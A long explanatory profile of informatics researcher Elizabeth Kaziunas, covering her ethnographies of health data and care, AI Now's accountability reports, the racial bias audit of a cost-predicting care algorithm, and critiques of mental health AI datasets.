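# Elizabeth Kaziunas on medical AI: bias, care and accountability

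## Health data and care before the AI work, to 2019

Elizabeth Kaziunas is an assistant professor of informatics at Indiana University Bloomington who studies how patients, families and care workers live with health data and health technology. Kaziunas studied English literature and religious studies at Macalester College and earned a master's in religion at Yale, then moved to information studies, earning a master's at Syracuse University and a doctorate at the University of Michigan. Mark Ackerman, a professor of human-computer interaction, supervised the doctorate and co-authored most of the early work. Ackerman's curriculum vitae (2023) dates the doctorate to 2017. Kaziunas then held a postdoctoral post at the AI Now Institute, a New York organisation that researches the social effects of AI, and led the Algorithmic Care Project there, a study of AI in health care. On the Indiana University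 staff page *Elizabeth Kaziunas*, Kaziunas identifies as an "interpretivist researcher" and describes combining ethnography with human-centred design.

Before AI Now, Kaziunas mostly studied health data and care rather than AI. The research focused on people with chronic illness in Flint, Michigan, parents of children with diabetes, and residents of Jackson, Michigan, who needed mental health or addiction care. It matters for the later critique because medical AI learns from health data, and these studies are about how that data is produced, who does the work around it, and what it leaves out.

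### Terms

Kaziunas publishes mainly in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, and computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how groups use them. The usual method is ethnography, in which the researcher spends time with people, observes and interviews them, and describes how their situation looks to them. Ethnographers choose people for what they can show about a situation rather than at random, so the method is suited to studying how something happens but not to estimating how often it happens.

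Health datafication means turning people's bodies, habits and illnesses into data that others can store, share and analyse. Blood tests and phones that count steps both do this. *The data will see you now* (2020), a report from the London-based Ada Lovelace Institute, calls the result an "Internet of Health" in which everyone has to "perform as a patient", under continuous monitoring, diagnosis and prediction. Behavioral health is the US term for mental health and addiction care.

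A clinical prediction model is a program that estimates a patient's risk or condition from data, often to decide who gets care. Developers build one from past records. Each record supplies inputs (age, prescriptions, earlier visits) and a label, which is the answer the model learns to predict, such as "admitted to hospital within a year". Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then run it on new patients, for whom nobody knows the answer yet.

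The label a model predicts is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. A hospital wants to know who is ill, but its files record only who received a diagnosis or how much each person's treatment cost. When the proxy doesn't match what it stands in for, a model can predict its labels very well and still direct care to the wrong people.

### Who is missing from the health record

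The Michigan research began in Flint. A profile published by the university's School of Information (UMSI) during Kaziunas's student years describes interviews with people with diabetes, hypertension or kidney disease, in a project with Ackerman and Tiffany Veinot, another Michigan researcher. Kaziunas wanted to understand "what counts as 'health information'" for someone who gets advice from a doctor, relatives, social media and television at once. Kaziunas and a fellow student, Pei-Yao Hung, also designed FIT, a prototype phone app that used video to teach people about their conditions. The designers imagined that users would upload what they knew from experience, such as recipes, how to work an insulin pump, or how to exercise when it is too cold to go out.

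Very little of that would fit in a medical record. *Designing for Lived Health* (Kaziunas and Ackerman, 2015) explains how this came about through the history of the personal health record, which people keep or control themselves. People had long kept such records on paper, writing births and deaths in a family Bible or listing medicines on the back of an envelope. In the 1990s, researchers in medical informatics still understood "personal" broadly. In 1998, for example, Iakovidis described electronic records that would include patients' own views along with notes on diet, exercise and mood.

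The meaning had narrowed by 2008, when the National Alliance for Health Information Technology, a US industry body, published definitions of three kinds of record. An electronic medical record belongs to one health care organisation. An electronic health record follows national standards so that several organisations can share it. A personal health record follows the same standards and may draw on many sources, but the individual controls it. The Alliance expected personal records to connect the individual with insurers, device makers, public health officials and research institutions. It gave family and friends a category of their own only if they had formal authority to act for the patient. Kaziunas and Ackerman call the omission "puzzling", since a sister or a close friend is often the person most involved in someone's health.

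They attribute the omission to the fragmented US health system, where reformers wanted one unified set of data for each individual that could pass between organisations. An influential 1991 report from the Institute of Medicine, which urged American providers to digitise their records, became the model, and "personal" came to mean "patient". The omission is easy to verify from the definitions, but the causal explanation is less certain. Iakovidis wrote seven years after the 1991 report, and in 2003 another widely cited report, from the Markle Foundation, still described a "person-centered" record that would cover a whole life. If the digital patient record caused families to be left out, it did so slowly and against some resistance. The failure of early commercial products doesn't settle much either. Google launched its personal health record in 2008 and discontinued it in 2012 because few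 people used it, which is consistent with the view that such products were too narrow, but also with other explanations.

Kaziunas and Ackerman propose designing for "lived health" instead. They borrow from medical sociology a contrast between the physician's technical "voice of medicine" and the patient's "voice of the lifeworld", which comes from daily circumstances. Chronic illness mostly concerns the lifeworld, because patients manage it at home, with other people, between appointments. A system for lived health would therefore start from relationships among family, friends, carers and community health workers, with the clinic as one setting among several.

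### Parents and glucose readings

In *Caring through Data* (2017), Kaziunas, Ackerman, Silvia Lindtner and Joyce Lee studied family members who did have plenty of health data, the parents of children with type 1 diabetes. The body makes little or no insulin in this illness, so somebody has to supply it, and too large a dose can push blood glucose dangerously low. The illness is harder to manage in very young children, who may not notice when their glucose is low and who eat and move unpredictably. A continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body, takes a reading about every five minutes, or nearly 300 a day.

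The parents used Nightscout, free software that copies readings from a glucose monitor to the internet, so that a parent at work can follow the glucose level of a child at school. Volunteers, many of them parents of diabetic children, wrote it because the monitors then on sale did not let them see readings from a distance.

Kaziunas and her coauthors found that looking after the child came to include looking after the child's glucose data. The readings let parents act early and from far away, but they also brought worry at any hour and friction between parent and child over the numbers and how closely a parent should watch. Within a family, a glucose reading can easily become a comment on what the child ate or whether the parent was paying attention. The researchers argue that designers should treat these social and emotional effects as part of what a health data system does, rather than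 leave them to the family.

Other research suggests that the benefits of glucose monitors often outweigh the burdens. *Parents' views about healthcare professionals having real-time remote access to their young child's diabetes data* (2022), a qualitative study, opens by reviewing earlier findings that many parents who use diabetes technology report better sleep, less worry and a better family life. The same review notes that users may feel scrutinised or judged when clinicians can see the data too. *Caring through Data* shows how a tool that relieves one burden can create another, but it should not be taken as evidence that monitoring makes most families unhappier. This matters for any prediction model attached to the data, because a person must still receive an alert about a child's risk, decide whether to believe it and act on it.

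Nightscout is also an example of patients and families building what they need without waiting for a manufacturer. OpenAPS went further. Its founder, Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, built a do-it-yourself artificial pancreas that reads a glucose monitor and adjusts insulin automatically. GeekWire reported that Lewis could then sleep through the night without a glucose alarm, and that more than 250 people worldwide were using do-it-yourself systems. ASU News' *Disrupting diabetes and challenging convention* (2017) reported that Lewis's open-source design offered more flexibility than anything on the market. By then Lewis had a grant of nearly $500,000 from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health charity, and was working on the project with two Arizona State University academics.

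Kaziunas remained interested in such groups, and a ProQuest profile lists "DIY Health", an ethnography of do-it-yourself and open-source health collectives, among Kaziunas's current projects. These groups are a hopeful example for anyone who wants patients to have a say in medical technology, because the users design the system themselves. They choose what it is for, and they can open it up and change it. This is close to the strongest form of participatory design (designing a technology together with the people it will affect). It is also demanding, and the few hundred people who could obtain a pump and a monitor, follow the instructions and accept the risk of automating their own insulin are hardly typical patients.

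Diabetes has another advantage that most of medicine lacks. The glucose reading is close to what matters and comes every few minutes, so a user soon finds out if the software has made a bad prediction. Depression and addiction have no such sensor, so the data on them come largely from clinic records, which depend on who reaches a clinic.

### Care in Jackson, Michigan

That dependence makes the Jackson fieldwork important to the later AI critique. *Precarious Interventions* (Kaziunas, Klinkman and Ackerman, 2019) is an ethnographic account of how people in the city dealt with their behavioral health from day to day. It looks at care as infrastructure, the CSCW term for background arrangements that let other activities go on. In Jackson these included clinical procedures, health policies, local resources and residents' different social circles.

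The authors found serious gaps in the delivery of care. People coped, at least in part, through informal practices that were often invisible to the formal system, while facing economic hardship and cultural concerns of their own. The authors call these official and unofficial arrangements together "ecologies of care". Creating and sustaining them takes collective labour, little of which is in anyone's job description.

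Meanwhile, the city was developing a community health record. The thinking behind it appears in the conference slides *‘Co-construction’ of community infrastructure to reduce health disparities*, by Michael Klinkman of the University of Michigan, a co-author of the 2019 paper; Don Nease of the University of Colorado; and Ken Toll of the United Way of Jackson County, a local charity. The three wanted to connect the "silos" in which community organisations and medical providers each kept their information, so that care could be better integrated. They described the work as sociotechnical design, meaning that they treated the technology and the people, institutions and rules around it as one system.

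The planned community record seems to answer the complaint in *Designing for Lived Health*, since it could hold some of what a clinic's record omits. Kaziunas and colleagues compared the plan with their fieldwork and drew a more cautious lesson, which they call "precarious intervention". They ask researchers to consider the collective labour that sustains care where infrastructure is broken, and the "high-stakes and varied costs of 'engagement'" for different people in the community.

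Taking part in a shared record can put residents at risk, though planners tend to talk about engagement as if it had no drawbacks. Suppose the record asks residents whether they use drugs or have trouble paying rent. A clinic that takes part gives up staff time, but a resident's answer might reach an employer, a landlord or a family court. HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records held by health providers, insurers and their contractors, does not generally bind a food bank or a church. A resident who doesn't answer may therefore be acting sensibly, but the record will have only a blank and no explanation for it.

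Klinkman both promoted the Jackson work and co-wrote the critique. This gave the researchers a close view of a real design effort, but it also gave one of them a stake in that effort. The paper is critical but not hostile. The researchers accept that the community record addresses a real problem, and they want its designers to know what they are building on.

None of this concerned a prediction model, but the step to one is short. Suppose that a developer trains a model on clinic records to find people at risk of depression, with a recorded diagnosis as the label. If clinics never diagnose depression in someone who does not have it, then for any group of people

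share with a recorded diagnosis = share who are ill × share of the ill whom a clinic has diagnosed.

Suppose 20 per cent of residents are depressed in each of two neighbourhoods. Clinics have diagnosed three-quarters of the depressed residents in the first, but only a quarter in the second, where people rely on relatives and friends. If a model's labels come from these diagnoses, they will put the rates of depression at 15 per cent and 5 per cent. A model that predicts the labels perfectly will rate the first neighbourhood as three times as risky as the second, though depression is equally common in both. If a health plan offers extra help wherever predicted risk passes 10 per cent, the second neighbourhood will get none. Testing the model on more records from the same clinics would not expose the mistake, because the test labels would have the same gap.

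Kaziunas's later claims about AI depend on this link between people's lives and the records made of them. The 2022 work on mental health datasets examines such data directly. It includes the paper *Disordering Datasets*, which the AI Now Institute's page *Elizabeth Kaziunas* lists under the names of Kaziunas, Varoon Mathur and Caitlin Lustig. The case Kaziunas made for local care on a podcast some years later is also consistent with what the Jackson residents were doing for themselves.

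The fieldwork can support the first half of the argument, that informal care exists, that it fills real gaps, and that the formal system often misses it. But the three-quarters and the quarter in the example are invented, and even a careful ethnography of one city cannot provide the true values for Jackson, let alone for the United States. Estimating them would require assessing a random sample of residents, including those who had never seen a clinician, and comparing the results with the clinics' files.

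## AI Now's reports and the case for accountability, 2018 to 2021

Kaziunas's work turned to AI at the AI Now Institute, then part of New York University. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the institute in 2016, and Whittaker later described it to Congress as the first university research institute devoted to the social implications of AI. In 2018 both founders also worked in the industry they were criticising, Crawford at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google. The institute worked on bias, civil rights, labour and the safety of critical infrastructure, and wrote for policymakers, the public and academics.

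Kaziunas led AI Now's Algorithmic Care Project, which the institute's profile of Kaziunas describes as "a sociotechnical study on the use of AI technologies in healthcare". The project therefore covered the clinics, companies and patients around medical AI as well as the software, much as the planners in Jackson had approached their community health record.

### The 2018 and 2019 reports

Kaziunas is one of ten authors on the title page of *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) and one of sixteen whom the institute credits with *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019). Both reports credit their authors jointly, so no passage in them is evidence of what Kaziunas alone thought.

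The 2018 report is mostly about algorithmic accountability, which means requiring those who build or use a system to explain it, let others check it and answer for harm. Its main health example is a home-care program in Arkansas. A state nurse had assessed Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, as needing 56 hours of help a week. In 2016 an assessor used new software that allotted her 32. Nobody gave Dobbs an explanation or a chance to object. Hundreds of other disabled people also lost hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state and won a ruling that the new system was erroneous and unconstitutional, but by then many people had gone without that care.

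Whittaker and colleagues also criticise companies for trying out medical AI on patients before anyone has shown that it works. For example, hospitals in several countries were testing IBM's Watson for Oncology when reporters obtained internal documents describing some of its cancer recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect".

Several of the report's proposals bear on such cases:

- **Secrecy.** Companies that sell software to government should waive trade secrecy and any other legal claim that prevents a full audit. Public buyers should demand the waiver before signing.
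- **Outside audit.** Independent experts should be able to examine important systems and publish what they find. The audit should extend to the origins of the training data.
- **Liability.** The report calls it an urgent priority to work out who is responsible when a system causes harm, but it does not propose a liability rule. It warns governments that they, and not their vendors, will ultimately answer for failures.
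- **Contesting a decision.** People whom an automated decision harms should be able to challenge and appeal it. The report asks for more money for legal help, since those most at risk are often least able to fight.

It also wants the regulators of each sector, including health, to oversee AI, because a general AI safety body would lack the expertise.

The 2019 report has a section on health, which KHIT Blog's *The 2019 AI Now Institute Report* (2019) reprints. It says that AI can accurately detect some conditions, such as diabetic eye disease, but that researchers had published little on how AI affects patients' health or experience of care. Much of the section is about the agreements that give technology companies patient data. In one, Project Nightingale, Google moved the records of Ascension, a large nonprofit health system, to its cloud and gained access to patient records for developing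 AI. A whistle-blower alleged that the records still identified the patients. The report adds that following HIPAA does not remove the risk of patients being identified. Researchers had already linked separate sets of "de-identified" records, and had reconstructed faces from MRI scans well enough for facial recognition to identify them.

The section then recommends giving patient groups, family caregivers, community health workers and nurses a say in medical AI. These are largely the people Kaziunas had studied in Michigan. It also argues that more data will not always correct a bias, because developers first have to understand the social conditions in which clinics collected the existing data. A study in *Science* that October provided unusually good evidence for this argument.

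### How predicting cost disadvantaged Black patients

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is an audit of a commercial program that health systems across the United States used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" schemes. These schemes give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Kaziunas had no part in the study. The researchers obtained the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their medical records and insurance claims.

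The program used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to produce a risk score. Its developers had left out race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the scheme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, a proxy for how much care the patient would need. Sicker people cost more on average, but the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, discrimination, and distrust of doctors.

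Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but next year's care will cost $10,000 for one and $8,200 for the other, who struggles to get to appointments. A model that forecasts both bills perfectly will give the second patient a lower score. If the cut-off is equivalent to $9,000, only the first will get a nurse. The second would have to become sicker, and therefore more expensive to treat, to qualify.

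Obermeyer and colleagues tested for this by comparing Black and White patients who had the same score. Writing E for an average, they found roughly that

E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, White]

but

E[illness | score, Black] > E[illness | score, White].

The program therefore predicted cost with little racial bias. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

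The researchers used a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. These figures, the best known from the study, measure the size of the disparity but not what a better program would achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no program could know in advance.

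Changing the label had a smaller effect. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, in the same way but with different labels, and looked at the patients each model put in the top 3 per cent.

| Label | Black share of top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
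| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. Both figures come from new models rather than the commercial program, which is why the first is below 17.7 per cent.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the company and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

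The 2019 AI Now report evidently uses the same case, but describes it loosely. Its health section, as KHIT Blog reprints it, refers to an algorithm from Optum, a large US health services company, whereas the audit does not name the manufacturer. It also describes the program as based on the number of services a person used. The label was in fact cost, and a count of services might have produced a different bias, because the Black patients in the audit made more emergency visits than the White patients but fewer outpatient visits.

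### Whether a better label is enough

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable". A developer can keep the same model and training process and change only what the model predicts. Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* objects that this reduces the difference between a biased and an unbiased algorithm to finding the right technical adjustment. AI Now had made a more general version of this objection in 2018, before the audit appeared. Whittaker and colleagues argued that technical fixes rarely leave room to ask whether an institution should use a system at all, who sets its objective, or who answers for the result. They gave the example of a "debiased" program that forecasts crime accurately for a police force that harasses Black neighbourhoods.

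The results support the audit on an important point, since a new label removed most of the measured bias and human judgement had not. Doctors made the final decisions for many patients, and 19.2 per cent of those who entered the scheme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 per cent. The 2018 report criticises automated systems for depriving front-line staff of the power to override decisions, but doctors at this hospital had discretion and it made little difference.

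But a better label is still a proxy, because a chronic condition counts only if a clinician has recorded it. This leaves the same gap as in the Jackson example. Zink, Morriss and colleagues (2023), in *Building Equitable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, warn of this problem in models that learn from insurance claims. The audit's blood tests and blood pressure readings are a partial check, but they also exist only for people a clinic has tested.

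Choosing a label also means choosing what the scheme is for. In the table, the patients selected for illness account for less of the hospital's spending than those selected for cost. A hospital that mainly wants to control its spending could reasonably prefer the original label, and no measure of accuracy can show that this preference is wrong. Zink and colleagues, who include Obermeyer, accept this. They consider whether medical AI could correct its own unfairness through work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend, and conclude that a person would still have to set the priorities. A new label also changes which patients get nurses without adding any nurses.

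AI Now's argument about who is accountable is stronger. The researchers found the bias because they happened to have the data, and the company helped correct it voluntarily. The 84 per cent figure comes from a first test, after which the two sides planned an improved version for a later release. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone compensated, or even informed, the patients the program passed over. Varoon Mathur, an AI Now fellow and later a co-author of *Disordering Datasets*, raised a related concern about hospitals' use of prediction models during the Covid-19 pandemic. "I'm worried about algorithms being the idea of where the responsibility gets shifted," Mathur said in an interview quoted in AI Now Institute's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* (2021).

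Still, some of AI Now's proposals would have helped more than others here. Its demand that vendors waive trade secrecy covers sales to government, so it would not have applied to a private hospital. A right to contest individual decisions would have helped even less. Dobbs knew about the lost hours, but a patient whom the care scheme overlooked had no decision to appeal, and a patient who checked the cost forecast would have found it about right. Outside audits are the proposal that fits this case, because the bias was visible only across thousands of patients.

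### Two kinds of opacity

Critics often call such programs "black boxes", a phrase that covers two problems. Some models combine so many inputs in such complicated ways that even their developers cannot readily explain a particular score. Others may be simple enough to explain, but the vendor will not disclose how they work.

The second problem, secrecy, was the main obstacle to finding the bias in the cost program. Anyone who knew that the program predicted cost could have suspected the bias, and anyone with the scores and the medical records could have confirmed it without understanding how the model weighed its inputs. *Assessing Risk, Automating Racism* (Benjamin, 2019), a commentary published with the audit, observes that most analysts have no access to widely used proprietary algorithms and so cannot identify what produces unequal results. A simpler model or a tool that explains individual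 scores may help with the first problem, but overcoming secrecy requires a contract or a law that forces disclosure.

The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. In a case that Whittaker and colleagues describe, Houston's school district used a vendor's program to decide which teachers to promote or dismiss. No district employee could explain or reproduce the results, even though the district had all the underlying data, and the vendor fought the teachers' attempts to see how the program worked. A judge found that using the program might violate the teachers' right to due process, and the district agreed to abandon it. The ACLU of New Jersey, a civil liberties group, reports the same difficulty in health care, where patients cannot find out why an algorithm suggests one level of support when their doctor recommends another.

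### US rules

American law offered patients limited help when AI Now was writing. Hoffman and Podgurski (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination in Health Care*, argue that a biased medical algorithm can violate two laws that prohibit discrimination in federally funded health programs, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. But they warn that plaintiffs would face many hurdles. Proving intent would be hopeless in a case like the cost program, where the developers had deliberately left race out. They therefore want patients to be able to sue over "disparate impact", meaning harm to a protected group whether or not anyone intended it, and they call for a federal algorithmic accountability act.

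The Department of Health and Human Services later addressed both bias and disclosure. Its 2024 rule under Section 1557 required hospitals, insurers and others receiving federal health money to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The cost program used age and sex, so the rule would have covered it, but a hospital that looked only at the inputs would have had little reason to suspect racial bias.

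A separate rule, which the department completed in December 2023, required developers of certified health record software to give the clinics and hospitals that use it information about the predictive tools supplied with it, including how the developers had tested those tools for fairness. The rule gives patients no right to see this information. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping the disclosure requirement, so the regulations may have changed since then.

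## The 2022 papers on mental health datasets and "noncompliant" patients

The researchers who audited the cost program could compare its scores with blood tests. Depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and suicide risk have no such test, so developers predicting them must take labels from somebody's judgement or from what people say about themselves. *Disordering Datasets* (Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas, 2022) examined three datasets labelled this way and the research community that used them.

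The paper came out of the Algorithmic Care Project, and its conclusions are the joint work of all three authors. Lustig and Kaziunas first analysed the technical literature and media coverage of AI in behavioral health. Mathur then led the work on the datasets, which all three read independently before comparing notes.

### A year of reading data files

The community, which Mathur and colleagues call "the Workshop", is a group of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that analyses human language. Every year its organisers release a dataset and a task, and teams from universities and companies compete to build the most accurate model. Other researchers later use the dataset and task as a benchmark to compare their own models, so any flaw in the labels can affect work beyond the contest.

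The authors used pseudonyms to question common practices as "critical friends" rather than blame individuals. But the dataset papers they quote identify the community as CLPsych, a long-running workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology.

The three authors used situational analysis, a method the sociologist Adele Clarke developed with colleagues. Researchers map the people, organisations, technologies and ideas in a situation, including themselves, and revise the map as they learn more. Over a year, the authors combined this with a "close reading" of the data. They examined the files as a critic might examine a text, asking who had supplied each column and why, and read related documentation, talks and papers.

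| Dataset | Size | Source of the label | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Over 10,000 childhood essays, and over 4,000 by the same people at 50 | Teachers' ratings at age 11; a distress questionnaire at 23, 33, 42 and 50 | Predict present and future psychological health from a childhood essay |
| Reddit | 10,000 users, 1.5 million posts | Experts' ratings of the risk in a user's posts | Predict the degree of suicide risk |
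| Twitter | 600 users, 3,000 tweets each | Users' own statements about a diagnosis | Predict a diagnosis of depression or PTSD |

Close reading can expose assumptions that accuracy scores don't reflect, but it can't show how common a problem is, and the authors did not set out to measure that. They studied one community and three datasets, partly because companies keep their data private and HIPAA protects clinical records.

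### Two children, scored 4 and 57

The school essays come from a British study that has followed people born in 1958 throughout their lives. At 11, the children had half an hour to write about their imagined lives at 25. Their teachers also rated their behaviour on the Bristol Social Adjustment Guide, where a higher score means more signs of a problem.

Mathur and colleagues compare essays by two children whose fathers were both classed as skilled manual workers. One child wanted to be a draughtsman, live near a river to fish, and later join the navy, and scored 4, with zeros for anxiety and depression. The other imagined working in a hospital, sewing, keeping fish and watching cowboy films, and scored 57, with 8 for anxiety and 6 for depression. Nothing in either essay obviously explains the gap.

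The authors suspect that the ratings partly reflect prejudice. Primary school teachers in the 1960s had little specialist training, and they may have seen poor children as troubled children. A simple model shows how this could affect a prediction. Suppose teachers add b points to the score of every poor child, whatever the child's real distress. A program that learns to predict scores from essays will then learn

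E[score | essay] = E[distress | essay] + b × P(poor | essay).

If spelling or vocabulary reveals a child's background, the program will rate some children as more distressed just because they write like poor children.

The pair of essays doesn't show that this happened. Both children had the same class label, so class as the dataset records it can't explain the difference between them. But two essays can't rule out a weak pattern across 10,000. The contest organisers supplied gender and social class so that teams could adjust for them, but adjusting for class would also remove any real distress that poverty had caused. This objection applies less to the adult questionnaires, because no teacher was involved when participants answered them.

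A more basic problem is the age of the essays, which are over half a century old. Children no longer write about becoming a matron, and a model trained on the language of 1969 may make errors on theirs. The dataset's creators suggested that such models could be "most valuable where administering detailed assessments is particularly costly or burdensome", but those places are likely to have the fewest specialists to catch a mistake.

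### People who already knew they were at risk

The Reddit dataset comes from a forum where people discuss suicidal thoughts. Experts used a standard rubric to rate users' risk, considering the thoughts and feelings users expressed and whether they mentioned a method. The creators wanted degrees of risk rather than a yes or no because specialists are scarce and must decide whom to see first.

Many of the people in the data knew they were depressed and suicidal, and had often already asked for help. Mathur and colleagues found accounts of medicines that had not worked, therapy people could not afford, and clinicians they had stopped trusting. A program that detects their risk would only identify what they already know. The authors ask what happens after software flags a person who has spent months looking for a psychiatrist who takes their insurance.

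A reasonable reply is that the warning is meant for someone else. Patients don't always tell a clinician about suicidal thoughts, and some of the posts describe hiding them. An outside warning might help in those cases if the person receiving it could offer something useful.

This condition is hard to meet when few users are at high risk. Suppose a platform screens 100,000 users, of whom 500 are at high risk. A model that catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else will produce 400 correct warnings and 4,975 false ones, so only about 7 per cent of the people it flags will be at high risk. These numbers are invented, but contest documentation also warned that false positives "or even true positives" could swamp health services with new cases.

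*Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), a paper from the field that builds such predictions, reports that people who had had poor experiences with either therapy or helplines were reluctant to try the other. Referring a flagged user to a helpline may therefore help least when that person has already been failed by care.

### A veteran whom software made 33

The Twitter dataset starts with people who wrote that they had depression or PTSD. A human annotator checked that each statement was genuine. The creators then collected these people's other tweets and added comparison users of similar age and gender. Contestants trained models to tell the groups apart by less direct signs, such as how often people swore.

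Many users give no age, so the benchmark's creators estimated it with software. They estimated that one man with PTSD was 33.6 years old, but his tweets describe serving in Vietnam and being diagnosed in 1980. If the tweets are true, he was probably around 60 when the benchmark appeared in 2015, and someone aged 33 that year would have been born after the diagnosis.

Age affects both mental health and how people write, so if the creators matched this man with someone in their thirties, a model comparing the two could mistake an older man's vocabulary for a sign of PTSD. We can't tell from one error how often the software was wrong, and Mathur and colleagues do not estimate a rate. But guessed ages are a poor basis for scientific findings about age, gender and mental health, which the benchmark was supposed to support.

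Correct ages would not solve the problem with the labels. If nobody falsely claims a diagnosis, then for people who write in a given way

P(disclosed diagnosis | language) = P(ill | language) × P(disclosed diagnosis | ill, language).

As in the Jackson example, the model learns the quantity on the left, not the chance that someone is ill. Here, though, to be labeled as ill, a person must have a diagnosis and be willing to announce it publicly. The model will therefore rank people correctly only if willingness and ability to disclose a diagnosis vary little with how people write.

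The dataset also overrepresents heavy Twitter users, most of whom had tweeted well over 1,000 times, and some of its accounts may be bots. Its creators chose depression and PTSD partly because both were common on Twitter, so the available data influenced which illnesses researchers studied.

### "Deleting the social"

Mathur and colleagues call these mismatches sociotechnical misalignments, meaning that a technical project assumes one thing about illness and care while people live with another. The term has nothing to do with AI alignment. They identify three:

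- **History.** Health information belongs to a time and place, but developers collect it with little regard for context. A teacher's rating from the 1960s becomes a fact about a child's mind.
- **Health care.** Developers imagine AI as a remedy for unequal care, while the people in the data describe local services that could not or would not help them.
- **Communication.** People write online for particular communities with their own humour and customs, on platforms that keep changing. Researchers treat the posts as clean observations of the "clinical whitespace", their name for the time between appointments.

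The authors connect all three to the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied the builders of early medical AI and concluded that their systems "delete the social". A dataset can keep a person's words but drop the circumstances that gave them meaning. Without that context, it is easy to see detecting illness as the obvious goal and the shortage of treatment as somebody else's problem.

They also argue that such datasets "disorder" the experience of illness. They are partly criticizing uncritical use of the DSM-5, the psychiatric profession's diagnostic manual. Many patients and disability activists find its central term, "disorder", demeaning. "Disordering datasets" also refers to their approach, in which researchers examine the habits of data science instead of looking for disease in patients. They worried that readers might take the phrase as an endorsement of the term "disorder".

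It is a prompt for researchers rather than a testable hypothesis, which limits what it can prove. Every dataset leaves out most of a person's life, usually harmlessly. An omission matters if restoring the missing facts would change either the prediction or what anyone could usefully do with it. The veteran's real age might well change a prediction. A Reddit user's failed search for a psychiatrist might not change the risk score, but it would change what response would help. By this standard the Reddit example is the strongest of the three, because the omission matters even if the model makes no error.

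### The case for making the datasets

The researchers who created and used these datasets had serious reasons for doing so. Many behavioral health systems are chronically short of trained clinicians, and assessments take up clinicians' time. Software that did part of that work might reach people sooner. For some, the aim was also personal. Glen Coppersmith's group, which works on suicide screening, describes a trade-off between privacy and a moral duty to act on information that could save lives, and favours letting people opt in.

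The creators of all three datasets took steps to anonymise the people in them. Mathur and colleagues had to get approval from a university ethics board and accept terms of use before they could see the data. The creators of the Reddit dataset involved the American Association of Suicidology, a professional body, in oversight. Contest notes often included calls for randomised trials before anyone relied on the models in a clinic.

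Mathur and colleagues acknowledge these protections but find them too narrow. Privacy rules govern who sees the data but do not address whether the prediction helps anyone. The opt-in principle also conflicts with one of the main attractions of social media data, the chance to pick up signs from people who don't know they are being monitored. The authors also found no evidence that patients took part in the community. Most contest teams consisted of computer and data scientists, although the workshop was meant to bring in clinicians.

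### Whether to build such systems at all

Mathur and colleagues doubt that participatory design, the usual answer to a lack of patient involvement, will always be enough. In some cases where AI systems harm patients, they write, "not designing or undesigning may be the only way forward", along with active resistance.

They reason that to work on a problem, developers must restate it in a form that software can process, such as sorting posts by risk. Patients who join the project can improve the categories, the wording of a warning and the rules about who receives it, but they can't turn a sorting program into affordable therapy. If they need therapy, inviting them to improve the program may only give it legitimacy it has not earned.

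This is a persuasive argument for including "do not build it" among the options when patients sit down with designers. It is less useful for deciding a particular case, since the authors give no test for when a system should not be built. They write of systems that harm patients, but they did not study one in use. Similar techniques had by then reached the US veterans' health system, suicide prevention call centres and large social media platforms, so a study of people whom software had flagged would have been possible in principle, though access would have been difficult. Not building a system also harms anyone whom a good warning would have saved. Nobody can weigh that harm against the harm a system does without evidence about what happens after a warning.

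### What dataset makers have changed

Later reviews suggest that the field has accepted much of the technical criticism. *A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources*, by Gong, Dai and colleagues, covers 229 datasets from 2001 to 2025. The recent ones more often involve clinicians, follow people over time, and combine speech or video with text. Some record how severe an illness is, not only whether it is present. Philip Resnik co-wrote both the survey and the paper that introduced the school essay task, so some of this criticism now comes from within the community that Mathur and colleagues studied.

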